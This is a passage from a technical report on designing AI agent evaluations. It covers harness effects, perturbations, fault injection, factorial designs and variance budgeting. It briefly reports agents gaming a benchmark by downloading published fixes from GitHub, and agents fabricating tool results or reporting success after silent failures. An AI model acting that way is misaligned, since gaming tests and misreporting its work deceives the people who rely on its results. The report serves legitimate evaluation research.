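| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |

For the same model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. One of the two 8-point gaps was between Goose and OpenCode when both ran MiniMax, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 18 points. No combination was rerun, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from the harness and how much from chance.

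The reported difference in tokens is much larger, at about 40 times between OpenCode and Goose, but it is probably exaggerated. The figures imply that Goose used about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen and 560 with MiniMax. A harness normally resends the whole conversation on every turn, and standing instructions and tool definitions alone take up about 800 tokens even in a minimal harness. Goose reports only a total, which may well leave out much of what it sent. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust, though they list token accounting among its possible causes. The counts for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK include cached text, and they differ by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

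The 27-point harness difference mentioned earlier, from *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (September 2026), is much larger but is based on much less data. On retail tasks in τ-bench (also written TAU-bench), GPT-4o's average score was 0.667 when it called tools directly and 0.400 in ReAct, a harness in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action.

That gap of 0.267 is a difference of four tasks out of 15, with one run of each. Direct tool calls did better on six tasks and ReAct did better on two. If the harnesses were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance 29% of the time. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 8 points in ReAct's favour to 61 points against it. The best evidence of a real effect is that ReAct was the worst harness for all three models tested, but the models attempted the same 15 tasks,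 so their results aren't independent. The result is a reason to run a larger test, but it isn't enough by itself to justify choosing a harness.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. They also repeated many of the runs with nothing changed, a control that the previous two experiments lacked. They used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, split into the 45 hardest and 445 others. On the hard tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%.

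Similar numbers of changed outcomes don't rule out a small, consistent advantage, so the larger set is more informative. On that set, Liu and Han compared the three harnesses using each of four models, and in eight of the 12 comparisons they ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

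The exceptions were large. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower than those of the other two harnesses. When the model reached its maximum output length in the middle of a reply, as it sometimes did, Claude Code prompted it to continue. OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was the best harness on the hard tasks, solving 27 of 45 in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the other 445 tasks, these two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. A tester who used only one of these models, or one set of tasks, could have reached the opposite conclusion about OpenCode.

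The effect of other settings can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning for another Qwen model, its score on the hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2.2 in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode. These figures are uncertain because there were only 45 tasks, but they show why a team shouldn't assume that a setting tested in one harness will work equally well in another.

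Differences may be larger in research tasks that need web search. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of Level 2 questions correctly in a ReAct harness and 84% in one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. This 28-point gap excludes runs that ended because of a provider fault, and shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The fault occurred when a web page failed to load, so the excluded questions may have been harder than average, and the true gap may lie between 14 and 28 points. ReAct also had different tools, including a browser instead of web search, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the planning.

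Some large gaps in published scores reflect how well someone connected the harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Leaderboards have a similar problem because different teams submit the entries. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 range from 33.9% to 49.6% across harnesses. However, nobody assigned harnesses to entries at random or made sure that each was set up equally well.

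It is also unclear which models are most sensitive to the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested eight models with each of six harnesses, found weaker models to be more sensitive. But on GAIA's harder questions, the strongest of the three Claude models had the largest gap, so a developer can't count on the problem disappearing as models improve.

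For established coding harnesses and software-repair tasks, a model's success rate in one harness usually predicts its rate in another to within about 5 points. The prediction is much less reliable for a particular pairing of model and harness, and costs measured in one harness can be badly misleading about costs in another. Liu and Han found that with some models the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much, without a detectable gain in solved tasks.

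### Noise, cost and blurred causes

Deliberate variation makes a comparison noisier if the two sides get different conditions. If a team tests two equally good models, each with a version of the instructions drawn at random from the first section's five, the draw alone will give the difference between their scores a standard deviation of about 13 points. Giving both models all five versions in equal numbers removes that noise.

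Varying the configuration can make an estimate more accurate when the conclusion is meant to cover several configurations. Suppose a new model's advantage over an old one varies between harnesses with a standard deviation of 4 points. With 500 tasks and an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.10, 40 passes of each model in one harness measure the advantage in that harness to within about 0.3 points. But the result will typically be off by 4 points as an estimate of the average advantage over all harnesses. Ten passes of each model in each of four harnesses take the same number of runs and reduce the typical error to about 2 points, provided the four are a fair sample.

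Cost is a stronger objection, though variation doesn't have to multiply the number of runs. In the earlier example, detecting a two-point drop took eight passes of the old and new versions. If the team instead runs two passes of each version in each of four harnesses, it has about the same chance of detecting an average drop of two points, but within any one harness it can reliably detect only drops of about four points or more. Richter and colleagues likewise used equal numbers of mice in their standardised and varied groups. *A multi-batch design to deliver robust estimates of efficacy* (2020) presents dividing an animal experiment into batches as a way to use fewer animals. For AI tests, spreading the planned runs over several days adds variation at almost no extra cost.

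Setting up the configurations is often the larger part of the work. Each extra harness needs an adapter, working tools and someone to check that it isn't failing for trivial reasons, and some harnesses use several times as many tokens as others. A team that doesn't have the resources to do this properly will learn more from one well-tested harness than from four if two of them are broken.

Varying the configuration can make it hard to tell why a score changed when several things change together and nobody records which runs had which values. A crossed design avoids this, and so does keeping one pinned configuration in every round of testing as an anchor. If the score drops in the anchor and in all the other configurations, the cause is probably something they share. If it drops in only one, the team can start by checking what is different about that configuration.

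*MedicalHarness* (2026) runs each harness as released, so it compares whole combinations of prompts, retry rules and output limits. This works for choosing between harnesses, but explaining why their results differ takes a second experiment. After finding OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B, Liu and Han reran the 73 tasks on which OpenCode had hit its output limit, twice each with the original limit and twice with a higher one. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 with the higher limit (p = 0.076), which supports the output limit as an explanation but does not confirm it.

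### A guide by purpose

The choice of what to pin depends on the decision that the test is supposed to inform.

| Purpose | Pin | Vary | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release gate | Tasks, grader, environment and the usual customer configuration | The release, plus a few other customer setups as a separate check | Average change from the old release |
| Comparison of models | Tasks, grader, environment and budget | Harness and prompt, with the same set for every model | Average difference, and whether the ranking holds |
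| Choice of product | Each product as sold, and the buyer's own tasks | Days and times of testing | Average success and cost per solved task |
| Assurance before deployment | The version to be deployed | Whatever will differ between users and over time | Spread, including the weakest conditions |
| Safety test for the worst case | The deployed system, with its safeguards, and the grader | Prompts, tools, faults and methods of attack | The most harmful result and how often it occurs |
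| Safety test for the highest capability | Model, tasks and grader | Prompt, harness, reasoning effort and number of attempts | The best score that can be reproduced |

A **release gate** is a test that a new version must pass before it reaches customers. It should detect a small drop and make the cause easy to find, so the main comparison has to be pinned and interleaved. For a coding product, the team might also test default settings, a resumed session and the second most popular model. It should set a separate limit on how large a drop it will accept in each setup, because a gain in one doesn't help customers who use another.

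A comparison of models can use one harness if the conclusion names that harness. To claim that one model is better in general, testers need to use several harnesses and run each combination of model and harness more than once, so that readers can see how large a difference chance produces. If each model gets its own prompt, testers should spend similar effort on each prompt and tune it on tasks that don't count toward the final score. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the tasks and keeping the rest for the final score.

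Every model should have the same internet access. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and blocked access to everything except the model.

**Choice of product.** A buyer gets a model and harness together and has no reason to force competing products to use the same prompt. Success rates may not be enough to choose between them. imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* (2026) tested three harnesses with two models on 64 coding tasks, and all six combinations solved between 44% and 52%. With GLM-5.3-Flash, one pass through the tasks cost $22.80 in Codex, which solved 33, and $45 in Claude Code, which solved 32. With a Qwen model, it cost $9 in Codex and $10.26 in Claude Code.

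Buyers should also count the failures they would have to pay for. In imec's tests, one or two agents in the Pi harness repeatedly got stuck in loops until they reached a four-hour limit. Assuming a fix was coming, imec left those runs out of Pi's results, so the published figures are better than what a customer would have seen at the time.

**Assurance before deployment.** A pre-deployment test should cover the conditions the operator can't control, such as how customers phrase requests and how often outside services fail. Suppose an agent handles refunds correctly 95% of the time in English and 70% of the time in Polish. If 90% of customers write in English and the rest in Polish, the average is 92.5%, which hides the much lower rate in Polish. The operator should report both rates and decide in advance the lowest rate it will accept in either language. If a condition was too expensive to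 test, such as a second model provider, the approval shouldn't cover it.

**A single fixed configuration can mislead when a safety test is meant to find the worst case.** NAAIMES recommends averages for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. For a deployed system, the tester keeps the safeguards on and looks for conditions in which they fail. Repeating one ordinary prompt many times is a poor way to find those conditions. If an agent reveals private data in none of 300 independent runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but only for that prompt and configuration. Changing one tool description could raise the rate to 50%. Once the tester finds a harmful result, they can repeat that configuration to estimate how often it occurs.

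A tester who wants to know whether a model could carry out a dangerous task should give it the best harness available, enough time and several attempts, and should record whether safeguards were on. Testing Opus 4.7 only in the ReAct harness would have understated what it could do on the GAIA questions by 14 to 28 points. The best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, so the tester should run the winning configuration again on tasks not used to choose it. If the model still succeeds, it has the capability. If every configuration fails, the tester has learned only that these methods didn't work, and someone with a better harness might still succeed.

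## How should deliberate variations be chosen and scored?

Suppose an agent that changes flight bookings passes 60% of its tests with the original instructions and 54% after someone rewords them. The agent may be sensitive to wording, the rewording may have changed some of the tasks, or the second set of runs may have been unlucky. To find out which, a team has to check that each rewording leaves the tasks the same before using it, and measure how much scores differ between runs when nothing changes.

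### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a planned change to the prompt, tools or environment that should not alter what counts as a correct result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. In a prompt, "Cancel my subscription" might become "end my plan". A flight database might label a field "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number" and give a time as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". The test software can also rename the parameters that the agent has to supply, then translate them back before it runs the tool, so that the database works as before.

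Testers can also make tools fail, which engineers call fault injection. A related practice, chaos engineering, deliberately causes failures in live systems to see whether they can handle them. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces chaos engineering to Netflix's Simian Army and applies its principles to agents. A fault can be loud, such as a timeout that gives the agent an error message, or silent, such as a search result that is missing its second half without any warning. Faults can also be temporary or permanent. An agent can get past a temporary fault by trying again, but it has to find another way around a permanent one.

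A tester might also change the agent's environment by giving the container less memory, slowing the network or leaving irrelevant files in the working folder. A team's own logs are usually the best guide to which of these conditions its customers will encounter.

### Checking that the correct result stays the same

Automated checks can approve paraphrases that change the task. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, a language model and a text-similarity filter had approved every paraphrase. One of the researchers then labelled 240 of them by hand and judged that 78 had changed the task. On one group of tasks, the paraphrases that changed the task lowered a robot model's success rate by 55.8 points, while the equivalent ones lowered it by 31.8. Mixing the two would have made the model look more sensitive to wording than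 it was. The only labeller knew the study's hypotheses, so the exact share of faulty paraphrases is uncertain.

A stronger procedure is to have several people judge the paraphrases before anyone sees an agent's results, because a tester who has already seen an agent fail on a paraphrase may be tempted to call it unfair. Three annotators did this for *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), and 319 of the 328 paraphrases kept the original meaning.

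*AgentDiff* (2026) uses a language model to check that correct solutions to the original and reworded questions would give the same answer. This check is necessary but not sufficient, because a paraphrase can keep the answer and still change the difficulty. One of Rabanser and colleagues' example questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase asks for "the population of paris", so the agent no longer has to identify the country and its capital. Rabanser and colleagues had told GPT-4o to preserve all the information in each task, but afterwards they filtered out only leftover formatting and very short texts.

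An agent that ignores most of its instructions can also pass every paraphrase test. To detect this in robot tasks, *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (2026) splits each instruction into parts, such as the action and the object. A paraphrase must preserve every part. A second set of instructions changes exactly one part, which also changes the correct result. A robot that still does the original task has not followed the changed instruction.

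Format changes are easier to check, because a program can convert the new format back and compare every value. The tester should also run the reference solution in the changed environment. Some conversions still lose information. For example, "2026-03-04" becomes "03/04/2026" in American style, which an agent could reasonably read as 3 April.

### Combining several changes

Suppose a team wants to test five changes: reworded instructions, renamed fields, temporary faults, a new date format and irrelevant text in search results. Each is either on or off, so there are 32 combinations.

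Testing five factors one at a time takes only six configurations, the original and one for each change, but it can't detect interactions between factors. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five harness components on 100 questions with a small Llama model, scoring the answers from 0 to 1. The best component scored 0.284 by itself. Adding a second component lowered the score to 0.217, and adding a different one instead lowered it to 0.212, but adding both gave 0.271. Tested separately, each addition would have seemed harmful, although together they barely changed the score. Some of this pattern may be chance, since there were only 100 questions.

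A full factorial design tests every combination and can reveal all the interactions, but it leaves less money for repeats. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) crosses six factors in 144 agent runs, one for each combination. Without repeats, the analyst can't measure run-to-run variability directly and has to assume that the more complicated interactions are negligible and treat the remaining variation as noise.

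Fractional factorial designs test a carefully chosen subset. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), which is about training small language models rather than testing agents, uses 16 of the 32 combinations of five changes. It codes each change as +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off, and keeps the combinations whose five codes multiply to +1. These are the five combinations with one change, the ten with three changes and the one with all five. Every change is on in eight of the 16 and off in the other eight, so its effect is

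$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{\text{on}} y_c - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{\text{off}} y_c,$$

where $y_c$ is the score of combination $c$. A team testing an agent would probably prefer the other 16 combinations, whose codes multiply to −1, because they include the unperturbed configuration.

With 500 tasks and an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.10, one pass of each of the 16 combinations in the fractional design gives 80% power to detect a two-point effect of any of the five changes. Changing one factor at a time would take eight passes of each of six configurations, or 48 in all, for the same power. The estimates differ slightly in meaning, because the fractional design gives the average effect of a change over many settings of the others, while the one-at-a-time design gives its effect on the original configuration.

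The 16 combinations in the fractional design also can't separate an interaction between two changes from an interaction among the other three. That is usually acceptable, because three-way interactions tend to be small. Smaller designs can't separate some effects that matter more. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests four components of an agent in eight of 16 combinations. Each component's effect can be separated from the two-way interactions, but those interactions are mixed with one another, so a strong interaction could come from either of two pairs of components.

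Twenty on-or-off changes give more than a million combinations. Instead of testing them all, the tester can draw each setting at random for every run and then estimate the average effects. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) develops this approach and shows that the resulting design resembles a full or a fractional one, depending on the chosen probabilities. Random draws suit broad surveys but not diagnosis, since a particular combination may never occur twice. To compare two models, the tester should give both the same random draws.

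### Searching for the worst case

Average effects don't show how badly an agent can fail. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write disturbed versions of user messages and tool outputs. They repeatedly revised that model's instructions to lower a reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. They then froze the instructions and tested 24 models, with four trials per task.

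Accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81% to 61% with disturbed tools and to 72% with disturbed user messages. The search selected disturbances that lowered performance, so these figures don't estimate performance in ordinary use. They also aren't each model's worst case, because the search targeted only the reference agent.

Wang and colleagues' user disturbances include contradictory instructions and changes to the user's main goal, which could change what counts as a correct result. The airline results for these disturbances are all multiples of 1/48, which fits 12 tasks run four times each, so they are much less certain than the number of models suggests. For one disturbance, in which users probe the limits of the agent's knowledge, the airline scores match the undisturbed scores exactly for all 16 models. Separate runs would almost never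 agree like this, so the table probably repeats the undisturbed scores. Searching for the worst case also doesn't guarantee that every disturbance is harmful, since adding irrelevant information to the user's messages in delivery tasks raised o3's success rate from 39% to 56%.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues' study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers more aspects of reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

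Each agent attempted every task five times under the original conditions. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In separate tests, the researchers injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2 and changed the format of data and tools. On GAIA, the format changes also altered the question, for example by putting it in lower case and adding "please".

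Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it tries a task. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeed, the score over $T$ tasks is

$$C_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t).$$

A task gets a consistency score of 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. These scores match the formula in the conference version. An earlier preprint contained a calculation error, so consistency scores quoted from it may not be comparable.

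The corrected formula still gives scores that are too high when there are few repeats. An agent with an even chance on every task should score 0, but with five runs it averages 0.2, because some tasks will split 4–1 or 5–0 by luck. Replacing $C_{\text{out}}$ with $1-\tfrac{5}{4}(1-C_{\text{out}})$ removes this bias for five runs. Consistent failure also earns a high score. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Another possible reason is that the smaller models reliably failed the hard tasks.

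They measure robustness by dividing accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under the original ones, and cap the ratio at 1:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}},\,1\right)$$

Faults, format changes and paraphrases each have their own ratio. Most models scored close to 1.0 on τ-bench and high on GAIA for faults and format changes, but they differed much more in their sensitivity to paraphrases. When GPT-4o paraphrased the tasks, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that misreading a question does more harm on GAIA because it can lead the agent to an entirely different web search, whereas τ-bench allows only a narrow set of actions.

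The study's 12 measures also cover the agents' action sequences, costs, confidence and rule violations. Outcome consistency was low for all models. Stated confidence was closer to actual success rates in recent models, but on GAIA it did not become noticeably better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. The newest models broke fewer rules, and incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and the quality of confidence estimates, improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses an earlier version of these results, with 14 models, to argue that benchmark protocols should require repeated runs.

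The finding on faults is weaker than it looks. According to the published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees anything, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the experiment ran this way, a fault reached the agent in only

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021,$$

or about 2% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls would then see a fault in about 19% of its runs. Even if every one of those runs failed, its robustness score would be about 0.81, so a score near 1.0 doesn't show that it can handle frequent faults.

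Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. They used a single harness for each benchmark, and another might give a different reliability profile. They set the temperature to 0, which they think may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to be most accurate. Reasoning models don't offer this setting and ran at their defaults, so comparisons of consistency between reasoning models and other models also reflect different settings. They did not test format changes as disruptive as a new version of a tool's interface.

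### How chance lowers a capped ratio

Capping the ratio at 1 causes another problem. If the reworded tasks happen to go better than the originals, the cap hides the gain, but if they happen to go worse, the loss counts in full. An agent that is completely insensitive to wording will therefore score below 1 on average. With $N$ tasks, $K$ passes under each condition, accuracy $p$ and an average $p_i(1-p_i)$ of $v$, its average score is roughly

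$$1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{2v}{NK}}.$$

For example, with 26 tasks, one pass under each condition, 60% accuracy and $v = 0.10$, the average score is about 0.94 even though the wording has no effect. This example does not estimate the error in the Princeton results, because five passes under each condition would raise the average to 0.97 and GAIA has many more tasks.

The penalty is larger for less accurate models. At 30% accuracy and the same $v$, the insensitive agent would average 0.88 with one pass. The robustness score can therefore rise when newer models are more accurate, even if they are just as sensitive to wording. Rabanser and colleagues saw modest improvements in prompt robustness among the latest models, and the cap could explain a little of that.

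Removing the cap eliminates most of this bias. The tester should report the uncapped ratio, or the difference in accuracy, with a confidence interval. A ratio above 1 then shows the reader that the system did better on the reworded tasks.

### The unperturbed control

An unperturbed control is an A/A test built into the experiment. The tester labels some extra runs of the original configuration "reworded" and interleaves them with the runs that really are reworded. If the capped ratio averages 0.94 for both the control and the rewordings, there is no evidence of sensitivity. If it averages 0.94 for the control and 0.80 for the rewordings, there is probably some evidence, but its strength depends on the number of runs.

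Total accuracy can still miss a real effect. If a new wording makes half the tasks easier and the other half harder, the total may not move. To detect this, the tester can count how often two runs of the same task give different results. Suppose a task succeeds with probability $p_a$ under the original wording and $p_b$ under the new one. The probability that an original and a reworded run disagree, minus the average probability that two runs with the same wording disagree, works out as

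$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = (p_a-p_b)^2.$$

If a system succeeds at a task 80% of the time with one prompt wording and 50% of the time with another, two runs with different wordings will disagree (one succeeds and the other fails) 50% of the time. Two runs with the same wording will disagree 41% of the time, averaged over the two wordings. The difference of 9 percentage points, which is 0.3 squared, is due to the change in wording. Averaging this difference over all tasks shows whether the wording matters, even if it helps on some tasks and hurts on others so that the overall success rate stays the same. Estimating the difference requires at least two runs of each task with each wording.

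*JudgeSense* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that act as graders. It takes a grader's agreement with itself across paraphrases of a prompt and subtracts its agreement when the prompt is repeated unchanged. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) includes such a control and measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In two identical reruns at temperature 0, the grader's verdicts on outcomes agreed with the original ones at 0.95 and 0.91. An equivalent rewrite of the prompt lowered agreement to 0.68, and replacing the names of the labels with neutral codes while keeping the definitions lowered it to 0.57. The grader was clearly sensitive to wording, including the names of the labels.

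In other tests, chance accounts for much of the disagreement. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a simulated user helps a coding agent only after its first attempt has failed, so first attempts with and without the simulated user take place under identical conditions. Even at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one condition and failed in the other on the first attempt. If a tester reworded the instructions and 12% of such tasks changed, chance could explain nearly all of those changes.

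Comparing the best and worst of several wordings exaggerates sensitivity further. Suppose a system passes a task half the time whatever the wording. If a tester tries five wordings once each, there is a 94% chance of at least one pass and at least one failure, so some wordings will probably look better than others even though they are all equally good. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that the gap between the best and worst wordings remained substantial after progressively stricter checks of the paraphrases. Bad paraphrases are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but ruling out chance requires repeated runs of the same wording.

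If money is short, a team can repeat only the original configuration and use its variability to judge single runs of the changed ones. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) does this with three runs of each original configuration. The method assumes the change does not affect run-to-run variability. To check that assumption, the researchers ran nine of the changed configurations repeatedly and the other 15 only once. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, as in the repeated judging experiment described earlier.

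### Lasting and silent faults

Tests with more persistent faults had much less reassuring results than the Princeton study. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. They ran two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three harnesses on 25 tasks with three seeds. Each combination ran once with a direct connection to the tools, once through a program that passed everything on unchanged, and once through the same program with faults, for 1,350 runs in total. The second condition controls for the injection software, which could itself slow down or break a tool.

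Faults lowered the average task-completion score, assigned by a language model, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Between 88% and 97% of the runs with faults still finished, depending on the model and harness, so a tester who counted only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the decline.

Iannillo and colleagues chose the faults by classifying 57,240 discussions from the public code repositories of MCP tools. Permanent faults made up 91.3% of the mix. People are more likely to report a fault that persists than one that clears on a retry, so the researchers present the mix as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often tools fail in use. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred were temporary or intermittent. The faults in the Princeton study, by contrast, mostly cleared on a retry, so the two studies' results don't contradict each other.

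Permanent faults also raise the question of whether the changed task is still equivalent to the original. If a tool never recovers and no other source has the information, the agent can't get the original correct answer, and the best it can do is say so. Scores fell by 97% on a task that depended on live data about games but by only 19% on unit conversion, which a model can often do from memory. A low completion score therefore reflects both missing information and poor handling of the fault. Testers should decide in advance what counts as a correct response to each permanent fault, and grade for that.

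The number of faults an agent encounters depends on how it works. Runs in one harness received 8.6 faults on average, compared with 2.3 and 1.8 in the other two, partly because the harnesses made different numbers of tool calls. Iannillo and colleagues therefore treat the differences in robustness between harnesses as only suggestive. Of the 450 runs meant to have faults, 55 had none. Excluding these increases the drop in the completion score from 60% to 67%, but it also selects runs by the agent's behaviour, since in 17 of the 55 the agent answered without calling a tool. It is best to report both figures and the number of faults per run. The larger model showed no advantage in the share of its score that it kept, but the interval was wide enough to allow a sizeable difference in either direction.

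Silent faults are harder to score because the tester needs to know what the agent could have noticed. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents sometimes made up results even after receiving an error message about a tool failure. A silent fault produces no error message, so whether the agent can discover the problem depends on what it looks at next.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied 1,191 runs with faults on τ-bench in *SSCBench*. In one kind of fault, the airline's system reports that it has changed a booking but leaves the booking as it was. An agent can discover this by looking up the booking again, but it might do so only after telling the customer that the change went through, or never. In 44 runs, the agent relied on false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected information in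 only 17 of these runs. In the other 27, the agent may have been careless not to check first, but it had not yet seen evidence against the information when it first used it. An instruction to verify every change might fix carelessness, but it would do little for an agent that has already seen the unchanged booking and still reports success. The log therefore needs to show when the fault occurred, when the agent first used the false information and when it first saw evidence against it.

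## How should a test budget be divided among tasks, prompts, graders and repeats?

When the number of runs is fixed, each extra wording, harness or judge leaves fewer runs for everything else. Suppose a team has a budget of 5,000 runs. It could run 500 tasks ten times each with one prompt, run them once with each of ten prompts, or write more tasks and run each one fewer times. The best choice depends on how much each source of variation adds to the error of the final score and on what the team wants to claim.

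### The variance of an average score

In a crossed design, each of $N$ tasks runs with each of $V$ prompts, $R$ times. If the tasks and prompts are random samples, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var(average)} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{tp}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NVR}$$

The four numerators are variance components. Task variance $\sigma_t^2$ comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, and prompt variance $\sigma_p^2$ comes from prompts that raise or lower scores in general. The task-by-prompt component $\sigma_{tp}^2$ is larger when a wording helps on some tasks and hurts on others. The residual $\sigma_e^2$, written as $v$ in the earlier power calculations, is the variance between repeated runs of the same task and prompt.

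Suppose the components are 0.10, 0.0004, 0.02 and 0.08. A prompt variance of 0.0004 means that the prompts' average scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. With one prompt and ten repeats, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{500} + \frac{0.0004}{1} + \frac{0.02}{500} + \frac{0.08}{5000}} = 0.026,$$

or 2.6 points. A single pass would have given 2.8, so the nine extra passes achieved very little. Ten prompts run once each give 1.6 points for the same number of runs. The table compares these with other ways to spend 5,000 runs.

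| Tasks | Prompts | Repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 10 | 2.6 points |
| 500 | 2 | 5 | 2.1 points |
| 500 | 5 | 2 | 1.7 points |
| 500 | 10 | 1 | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1 | 1.4 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 points |

The residual term is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of runs. A repeat reduces only that term, while a new task or prompt reduces it by the same amount and reduces other terms too. For estimating an average, repeats therefore make sense only when the team has run out of tasks and prompts or when new ones take a lot of work to create. Rewording a prompt takes almost no effort, but writing a good agent task can take days. A team also needs repeats to measure how consistent the agent is on each task.

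If the team can choose the number of both tasks and prompts, the best number of prompts for $B$ runs is $\sqrt{B\sigma_p^2/\sigma_t^2}$, which is about 4.5 here. If the team cares only about accuracy on these 500 tasks (benchmark accuracy), the first term disappears. The standard error is then 2.1 points for one prompt run ten times and 0.8 points for ten prompts run once each.

A component's share of single-run variance is a poor guide to its importance. In this example, prompt variance is only 0.2% of the total for a single run. But when one prompt is run ten times, it makes up 61% of the variance of the average, because repeating the same prompt doesn't average out prompt variance.

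### Comparing two models with the same prompts

Much of this error cancels in a comparison. Take the five versions of the instructions from the first section, with success rates of 80%, 74%, 70%, 62% and 54%. If a new model scores 78%, 72%, 68%, 60% and 52%, the drop is two points with every version. A team that tests both models with the same version will find this drop whichever version it picks, even though success rates differ by up to 26 points between versions.

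Suppose instead that the new model scores 72%, 74%, 72%, 62% and 50%. The average drop is still two points, but the first version shows a drop of eight and the third a gain of two. This is an interaction between model and prompt, and sharing a prompt does not remove it. For two models tested on the same tasks and prompts, the variance of the difference is

$$\text{Var(difference)} = \frac{\omega_t^2}{N} + \frac{\omega_p^2}{V} + \frac{\omega_{tp}^2}{NV} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{NVR}$$

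where each $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true difference between the models across tasks, prompts or combinations of the two. The general difficulty of a task and the general effect of a prompt have both dropped out.

A regression test can therefore pin factors that a general claim has to vary. If the team ships only the first version of the instructions, the eight-point drop is the right figure for its customers, and the interaction between model and prompt is part of what the team wants to measure. If the tasks are pinned too, only the residual term remains, and the formula is the one used earlier for two pinned configurations. Testing whether the new model is worse in general requires several prompts. In the example, the drop has a standard deviation of 4 points across prompts, so even five prompts leave a standard error of 1.8 points.

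The prompt effect doesn't cancel when a team compares a score with a fixed threshold, such as a minimum safety rate of 80%. A lenient prompt could then raise a model's score above the threshold.

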